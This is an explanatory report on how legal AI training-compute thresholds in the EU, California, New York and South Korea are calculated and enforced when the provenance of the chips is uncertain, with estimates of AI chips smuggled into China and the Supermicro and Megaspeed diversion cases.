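# Enforcing AI compute thresholds when the origin of the training chips is uncertain

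## What are compute thresholds, and what does chip provenance have to do with them?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law, above which the developer of an AI model (the company that trains it) takes on legal duties. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have each enacted at least one. The thresholds are measured in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer makes the first count, and anyone checking it needs to know how many chips the developer used, what kind and for how long. This is hardest to find out when the chips came from smugglers, resellers or several suppliers, or when the developer rented them through intermediaries.

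### Operations, chips and clusters

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to the EU rules by the law firm WilmerHale, confuses the two when it describes training compute as a number of operations "per second". The legal limits apply to the total, so they cover large training runs regardless of how fast the computers are. A limit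 on the rate would cover fast computers instead.

The totals are so big that legislators write them as powers of ten; 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. At that speed, one H100 would need a little over three years to reach 10^23 FLOP, about 317 years to reach 10^25 and nearly 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^26 in about 116 days, though in practice they would take longer because no training run achieves peak speed.

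Developers train large models on clusters, which are groups of thousands of chips wired together to work on one model. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images, and the rest are designed only for AI. Some developers own their clusters, and others rent time on them from cloud companies. A developer can also do both for the same model.

Developers first pre-train a model, which teaches it general patterns from a very large body of data, and then fine-tune it for particular tasks or behaviour. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, while the EU's total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

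### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, such as helping someone to build a weapon or break into computer systems, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Training compute is a stand-in for these capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using it. Compute roughly tracks capability. Developers can estimate it before training starts and know it before release. It tracks cost, so a threshold falls on the companies with the most money. Outsiders, including the cloud companies that supply the computing, can potentially verify it without seeing the developer's secrets.

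The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, observed patterns in which a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and would disappear under a more gradual measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* responds that all-or-nothing scoring is often the measure that matters, since a sum is either right or wrong. On either view, more compute tends to produce a more capable model, but no one can predict exactly what that model will be able to do.

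Training at the frontier takes millions of dollars and specialised hardware, so a high compute threshold leaves out universities, small firms and individual researchers, with no need for a separate exemption.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required reporting above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed it.

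Training compute has become a worse proxy for a model's capabilities over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that better algorithms give developers the equivalent of a doubled compute budget about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP run with roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold for the most capable models. Enhancements after pre-training can add the equivalent of five times the training compute, and in some cases more than twenty times. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

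Erben and colleagues add that newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation when answering, which a count of pre-training operations misses. They still judge training compute the best measure available before release, but would use it only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny. That seems about right, since a filter can be useful even if compute is only loosely related to danger, as long as people can trust the count.

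### The thresholds now on the books

The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026). The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. It helps identify which models count as general-purpose, alongside the ability to generate language, images or video. It is only an indicator, so a model below it may still qualify and a model above it may not (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

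California's SB 53 is a narrower successor to the vetoed bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes two tiers of duties, one for every developer of a model above 10^26 operations and a heavier one for those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the statute's text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that a March 2026 amendment changed the scope of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by adopting California's compute and revenue thresholds.

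South Korea set its compute threshold in a decree under the AI Basic Act. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, gives the threshold as 10^26 FLOP or more, and the US International Trade Administration's exporter guide, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, gives the same number.

| Law | Threshold | Status | What crossing the line triggers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator | Duties apply since August 2025 | Technical documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy | WilmerHale |
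| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Duties apply since August 2025 | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, then model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | AI Act Service Desk; WilmerHale |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | A public transparency report and reports of critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | AGORA |
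| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Above 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California, with 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP or more, plus two further conditions | In force since January 2026; fines deferred for at least a year | Risk assessment and mitigation over the model's whole life, with results sent to the Ministry of Science and ICT | Shin & Kim |

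A developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train falls between the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, so it must notify the Commission but has no obligations under the other three laws. South Korea's law may not cover even a model well above its threshold, because the law applies only if the model also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of broad and significant impact on life, safety or fundamental rights. In the EU, the Commission can decide to place even a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class.

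All of these thresholds may change. The Commission can amend the EU's. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). South Korea has a working group reviewing the whole AI Basic Act, and BSA, the software industry's trade association, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion (*Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act*, 2026).

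### What provenance can and cannot settle

Hardware provenance is the record of who made, sold, owned and used a chip, and where it is. A chip's history can be uncertain in four ways, and each affects the count differently.

Uncertainty about origin means not knowing who made a chip, which model it is or who has held it. The chip's model determines its peak speed, and sales records help show how many chips a developer could have had. Uncertainty about ownership is common in ordinary business, because a cloud company, leasing firm or subsidiary may own the chips that someone else trains on. A regulator needs to know who the owner is because the owner often holds the records.

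The location of the machines determines whether anyone can inspect them and which country's authorities have power over them, so uncertainty about location leaves both unclear. The laws in the table apply well beyond the borders of the places that passed them. New York's covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a covered model may have been trained on another continent, in a building that no New York official will enter.

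Uncertainty about use, meaning what the chip computed, for whom and when, comes closest to the legal question. A chip used all year to answer customers' queries contributed nothing to a training run, even if its paperwork is unclear. Each kind of uncertainty can also exist without the others. Nobody outside the company may know what a chip ran, even if it has complete invoices and is in a well-known data centre, and a smuggled chip may have complete and accurate logs.

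None of the thresholds in the table depends on where a chip came from. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. SB 53 refers to a quantity of computing power, and its definition of a frontier model does not mention who sold the hardware or whether the sale was lawful. The Korean conditions concern compute, technology and risk. An operation on a smuggled chip therefore counts the same as one on a lawfully bought chip. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on smuggled hardware is below the EU's 10^25 threshold, though it may have broken other laws.

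Provenance matters here as evidence of how much compute was used. Erben and colleagues give four reasons for relying on training compute, and uncertain provenance weakens one of them, which is that outsiders can verify it. A cloud company can confirm how much computing it supplied only if the regulator knows which company it was and the company kept records. The other three reasons mostly hold, because a model's compute tracks its cost and its capability regardless of who sold the chips, and the developer can still calculate the compute in advance.

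Even when the chips' paperwork is missing, a developer can calculate the total training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. But the developer also supplies those inputs, and hardware records are valuable largely because other people hold some of them.

### Export controls are a separate body of law

Export controls restrict who may receive goods. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the terms several times. Moving lawfully sold chips to a buyer or country barred from receiving them is usually called diversion. Export controls apply to the transfer of chips, while compute thresholds apply to the amount of computation used to train a model. News coverage tends to confuse diversion with compute thresholds because both involve AI chips and government limits.

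Export controls apply to the transfer of a chip and depend on its specifications, recipient and destination. A seller can violate them even if the chip is never used. Compute thresholds instead impose duties based on the number of operations used to train a model. A company can therefore comply with one kind of rule and breach the other. It might buy every chip lawfully but fail to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or it might train a small model on diverted chips without triggering duties under any compute threshold.

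The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, has also worked on compute thresholds. In 2024 it proposed two rules under President Biden's executive order. One would have required developers and cloud companies to report on models above set amounts of compute. The other, a know-your-customer rule, would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers who rent large amounts of computing power to train large models. The second rule would have helped with both export policy and checking compute figures. After President Trump revoked the order, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* called the fate of both proposals uncertain.

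A breach of export controls can lead a developer to hide facts that a regulator needs to apply a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model on diverted chips and then offers it in the EU, where, as WilmerHale notes, it must keep records of how it estimated its training compute. If it based the estimate on hardware use, a complete record would state the number and type of chips and how long they ran. That record could expose the developer and its suppliers to an export investigation, so the developer has a motive to leave out the diverted chips. If it also leaves their compute out of the total, the declared figure will be too low.

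Sellers and intermediaries have the same motive to keep quiet as the developer. Their silence is probably the more serious problem for a regulator, because an outsider would check the developer's account against their invoices and rental records. Both the account and the records can therefore be missing.

A developer with a motive to conceal where it got its chips could still declare its training compute correctly. If it refuses to name its suppliers, a regulator may reasonably suspect a problem with the purchase, but can infer much less about whether the model is above the 10^25 threshold.

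## How is training compute calculated, and how precise is the result?

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware or from its model. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. The architecture-based estimate multiplies the size of the model by the amount of training data. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains both, and a developer may use either method or another one, as long as it records its assumptions. Erben and colleagues point out that chip drivers and compilers (the software that turns a program into instructions for the chip) affect how many operations a machine actually performs, so every figure is an approximation.

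### Counting from the hardware

The formula for the hardware-based estimate is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is a chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed the run achieved.

The number of working chips, N, can change during a run. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues would accept averages instead of a log for every chip. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer whose chip count changes applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. If the developer mixes several types of chip, H becomes an average weighted by the number of each type. A chip without reliable records therefore leaves a gap in N, and perhaps in H.

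A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Storing each number in fewer bits makes the chip faster but the numbers less precise. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, but a developer still needs to know which format it used at each stage, because pairing a utilisation figure with the wrong peak speed would double or halve the result. Two jobs with different formats sometimes share a chip, and monitoring software cannot separate their utilisation. For such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the lowest-precision format, which errs towards a high estimate.

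Utilisation is usually the least certain of the four terms. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish, and language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. Developers often publish their chip-hours but not their utilisation, a problem the European Commission met in its worked examples, where it had to assume 50%. One example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, an older type of chip with a peak of about 300 trillion operations a second. Its training compute comes to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, but would be 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold, if utilisation were 45%.

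The hardware method covers everything the chips did, however unusual the training technique. Its main weakness is that it therefore cannot separate operations that count from those that don't. It also misses work on machines the developer does not control, such as data generated by another company's model. Erben and colleagues still prefer it for regulators because it is simple and lets developers keep their model designs secret.

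### Counting from the model

The architecture-based estimate for most large language models uses a shorter formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting a token again each time the developer reuses it.

The six comes from the two stages of training. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust the model to reduce its error. It calculates how the error depends on each parameter and how it depends on the values that each layer passes to the next. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations per parameter. If a developer freezes some parameters,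 leaving them unchanged while training the rest, those parameters need four operations instead of six.

The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's specialised parts. The parameters in the other parts are not used for that token, so P should include only the active ones. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP if P includes only the active parameters, about an eighth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Including all the parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the threshold.

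The EU's definition of P changed during drafting. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a draft from the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, defined P as the number of parameters active in each forward pass. The final guidelines define it as the total number of parameters but offer the formula only for "some dense large language models". For other designs, the developer multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass. This gives the same result as the draft because inactive parameters add no operations, but a reader could easily apply the final formula to a model with inactive parameters and overstate its compute.

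### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, in 2024 and disclosed unusually full details of its training. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the training budget in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model.

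That figure leaves out attention, the process by which a language model compares each token with others in the same passage. Relative to the six operations per parameter, attention adds a fraction roughly equal to the passage's length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers the model uses to represent one token). Llama's width is 16,384, so attention adds about 4% for the 8,192-token passages that made up most of its training and about 67% for passages of 131,072 tokens. Only about 5% of the training used these long passages, so the average addition is about 7%, which raises the total to roughly 4.1 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues report 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation and conclude that the simple formula is good enough in most cases. The formula would be much less accurate for a model trained mainly on long documents.

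The Commission tries to exclude such cases in its guidelines by limiting the formula to "large" models. A footnote defines these as models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the passage length in tokens. Even a model with a million parameters would pass that test for a passage of 131,072 tokens. The test should use the model's width instead of its parameter count, so the footnote probably contains a mistake.

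For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card (a short technical description published with a model) gives 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. This figure already combines N and L, and equals 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak BF16 speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips and 38% in the long-passage stage. Using 41% gives 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, while 43% gives 4.7 × 10^25 and 38% gives 4.2 × 10^25.

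The hardware-based estimate is therefore about 18% above the simple formula and 11% above the detailed count. Breakdowns explain little of the gap. Chips failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilisation by only about 1%. The gap may exist because the chip-hours include fine-tuning and test runs, or because Meta measured utilisation when training was going well.

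The two estimates are also not fully independent. NVIDIA calculates utilisation by dividing the number of operations a model's design requires by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. A hardware-based estimate that uses a utilisation figure calculated this way therefore depends on an architecture-based count, and any mistake in that count will affect both estimates. Comparing the two therefore gives a regulator a weaker test of honesty.

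### What the EU includes in the total

Using either formula requires deciding which activities to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

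This broad count applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, the developer counts only compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. The same model can therefore have two correct training compute figures under EU law.

The difference comes mostly from synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model generated. If the data is private, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. Generating the discarded samples can easily take more compute than the training itself. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the generating model is the same size as the new one and the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token it keeps requires 26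 operations per parameter, more than four times what the simple formula gives.

Synthetic data that is publicly accessible does not count, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from everything else on the internet. Several other kinds of work do not count either:

- safety tests and other evaluations, which measure the model without improving it
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what people learn from them
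- training the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one
- training reward models, which score another model's answers during its training
- repeating calculations to save memory

The last exclusion complicates the hardware method because the chips do perform the repeated calculations, so the developer has to use a utilisation figure that excludes those calculations.

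Fine-tuning always counts toward the total, but its share varies greatly between models. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of pre-training. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, work after pre-training took about 20% of the compute. A developer that reports only its pre-training run may therefore understate the total slightly or substantially, depending on the model.

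### Disputes over what should count

The Commission's final guidelines depart from the advice of Erben and colleagues in several places. Both also differ from the method favoured by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, in its *Issue Brief*.

| Type of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data | No rule |
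| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Do not count | Do not count | Do not count |
| Parent model in distillation | Its training does not count | Its training does not count, but running it does | No rule |
| Reward models and other helpers | Their training does not count | Their training counts only if they and the main model train each other | No rule |
| Several models combined into one | The training of all of them counts | A shared base counts once; in some cases only the largest model counts | The training of all of them counts if the developer then trains them together |
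| Low-precision operations | Count the same as any other | Count the same as any other | Count the same as any other |

Erben and colleagues argue that a reusable synthetic dataset should be treated like any other dataset, because nobody counts the effort that went into human writing and an auditor would struggle to tell which model produced a given text. They admit that recital 111 supports the opposite view. The Commission had little room to adopt their position, since the recital explicitly mentions synthetic data.

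The rule for combined models can change a total by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. Under the guidelines, the total is at least 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP before any further training, because they expect such a combination to draw on existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They accept that regulators may have to return to counting all the models if developers exploit this method.

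Some experimental models complicate equal counting because they use such simple numbers that additions replace most of the multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for these models, but they base that figure on energy saved rather than on a count of operations. Using it would cut the declared total to about a fortieth, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat all precisions equally.

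The Frontier Model Forum's brief proposes the least reporting. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. The brief also describes the architecture-based method as more precise and often preferable, while Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware-based method. Developers know their own designs and have good reason to trust a formula based on them, but a regulator has to consider what it could check.

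All three approaches leave out a great deal of work that happens before the final training run. *A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use* covers research by Jacob Morrison, Noah A. Smith, Emma Strubell and colleagues on a family of openly released models. Development took 82% of the GPU-hours for those models. If that share held elsewhere, a project with a final run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Open research models may not be typical of commercial ones, but the omitted compute is clearly not negligible.

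*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team, describes how distillation, synthetic data and reward models can weaken the link between a model's training compute and its capabilities. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its parent's capabilities using 3% of the parent's training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's own training would miss nearly all the compute behind those capabilities. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took the equivalent of about 25% of its pre-training compute, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case. OpenAI's researchers gave a reward model much of the credit for the company's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the EU's compute total would leave out the training of such a model.

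There is a good case for counting all of this. Developers would be tempted to shift compute to whatever a rule leaves out, and Erben and colleagues warn that every definition gives developers a reason to design around it. A full count would also prevent many disputes about which stage of training an operation belonged to.

The practical objections seem stronger the more the threshold is meant to pick out the most capable models. One parent model can be distilled into dozens of others, and adding its compute to each would put small, weak models in the same class as the parent. Failed experiments often inform several later models, and there is no obvious way to divide the experiments' compute among them. Nobody knows how to convert a reward model's training into a share of another model's abilities. Still, excluding parent models is the hardest exclusion to defend when one company trained both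 models, because that company knows exactly how much compute the parent took. It could report that figure separately from the total.

### How wide the error can be

The guidelines accept an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because developers sometimes have to estimate before training ends. Its stricter April 2025 draft presumed approximations to be valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%, the figure the Frontier Model Forum also uses. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists the 30% margin among the changes.

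Because the margin is a share of the reported figure, the true value can lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1.3 times that figure. A report can therefore be too low to settle the matter or too high to settle it:

- 10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24
- 10^25 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 × 10^25

If a declared figure falls between these two values, the model's true compute could be above or below 10^25. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24, for example, may have used as little as 6.3 × 10^24 or as much as 1.17 × 10^25. If the true value were 1.1 × 10^25, the model would still be over the threshold, but that would not by itself show that the developer's estimate was careless.

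The choice of method can matter more than the margin. Erben and colleagues compared both estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the methods never differed by more than a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. Given the large standard deviation, a few of the 23 pairs probably differed by more than a factor of two.

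If two methods differ by a factor of two, they can put the same training run on opposite sides of the threshold, even with a 30% margin on each figure. For example, one method might give 7.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and the other 1.46 × 10^25, which is above it. The developer may choose its method, so it could report the lower figure in good faith.

Erben and colleagues would prevent this by requiring both estimates and averaging them. They recommend the geometric mean in their main text but the harmonic mean in their annex. Here the geometric mean is 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.7 × 10^24, below it. The inconsistency is presumably an oversight, but it shows that the choice of average can determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

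Missing utilisation data widens the range further. H100 chips working in BF16 would need about 4.7 million chip-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP at 60% utilisation, but about 14 million at 20%. Someone who knew only that a developer had used 10 million H100-hours could not tell whether the model was above the threshold.

Most of these problems don't matter when a model's training compute is far enough from a threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, the full range of plausible utilisation gives estimates from 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, all of them above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in California, New York and South Korea.

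## How many AI chips have an uncertain origin or owner?

Nobody has a full count. Researchers have studied chips smuggled into China most closely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so the number of physical chips may differ. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's capacity.

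The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and chips that changed owners lawfully without a public record. Nobody has measured those groups as carefully.

### How Epoch AI made its estimate

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then be sold to a buyer in China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the number of smuggled chips separately at each point and combined the results.

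To estimate how many chips left the supply chain, Epoch AI collected 12 cases of alleged diversion from indictments and news investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of that capacity. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its range for the detection rate is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

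A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Epoch AI assumes that half to all of the Supermicro servers reached China, that none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did, and that reports in general are about 80% accurate. Taking the middle of each range cuts 282,000 chips to about 150,000. If those are a quarter of all diverted chips, the total is about 600,000. At a detection rate of 80% it would be about 190,000, and at 10% about 1.5 million. Epoch AI's simulations give nearly the same spread, with a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has observed. Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they usually miss by auditing a random sample of returns, but there is no equivalent for smuggled chips.

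The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters have talked to dealers. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers for 2024 and, for most of the period, between about 200 and 12,000 chips per dealer per year. It then added roughly a fifth for chips that bypass dealers. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is so high because it multiplies a large number of dealers by high sales per dealer.

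Epoch AI's combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale estimate, even though Epoch AI gave the diversion estimate more weight. Both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable only if the two estimates have different sources of error. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both estimates draw on news investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000, though its interval leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000.

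### Earlier estimates and the paper trail

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024 alone. Extrapolating from known cases, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China that year, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would be about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it considers these data patchy and likely unreliable.

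Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure through 2025. Epoch AI compares both with its own medians:

| Period | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Earlier estimate, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
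| Both years | 378,000 (combined) | 466,000 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Over both years, Epoch AI's chip count is 23% higher than the earlier estimate, but its capacity figure is 47% higher. The capacity difference is larger because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. For 2025, it assumes an even split between Nvidia's Blackwell generation and older models.

The three estimates overlap substantially, but this is weak confirmation because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged the number or size of dealers, all three estimates would contain the same error.

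Counts based only on documents are far lower than Epoch AI's. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and trade data. It identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would contain about 440 chips, bringing the total to roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's chip count. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and the university records cover only about six months. Still, someone tracing a particular cluster through public records should usually expect to find nothing.

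### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The accused are Yih-Shyan Liaw, the co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). Supermicro, which is not a defendant, put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and said that the alleged conduct broke its rules.

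Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was still at large when prosecutors announced the case.

The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers sold to an alleged front company in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI estimates that they contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors specifically trace about $510 million worth of the servers to China, in April and May 2025, though they also allege that most of the company's servers ended up there. If the mix of chips was the same throughout, the $510 million worth would contain about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that one in every 20 dollars Supermicro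 earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company.

The case against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, is much less advanced. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, as possibly diverted. But some of those chips could have been in storage or at a site that the catalogue did not cover, which is presumably why Epoch AI's range for this case starts at zero.

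US authorities have investigated Megaspeed since 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. It had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them US goods and will probably not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The department did not say that diversion had taken place. Singapore is continuing its own investigation, as The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports.

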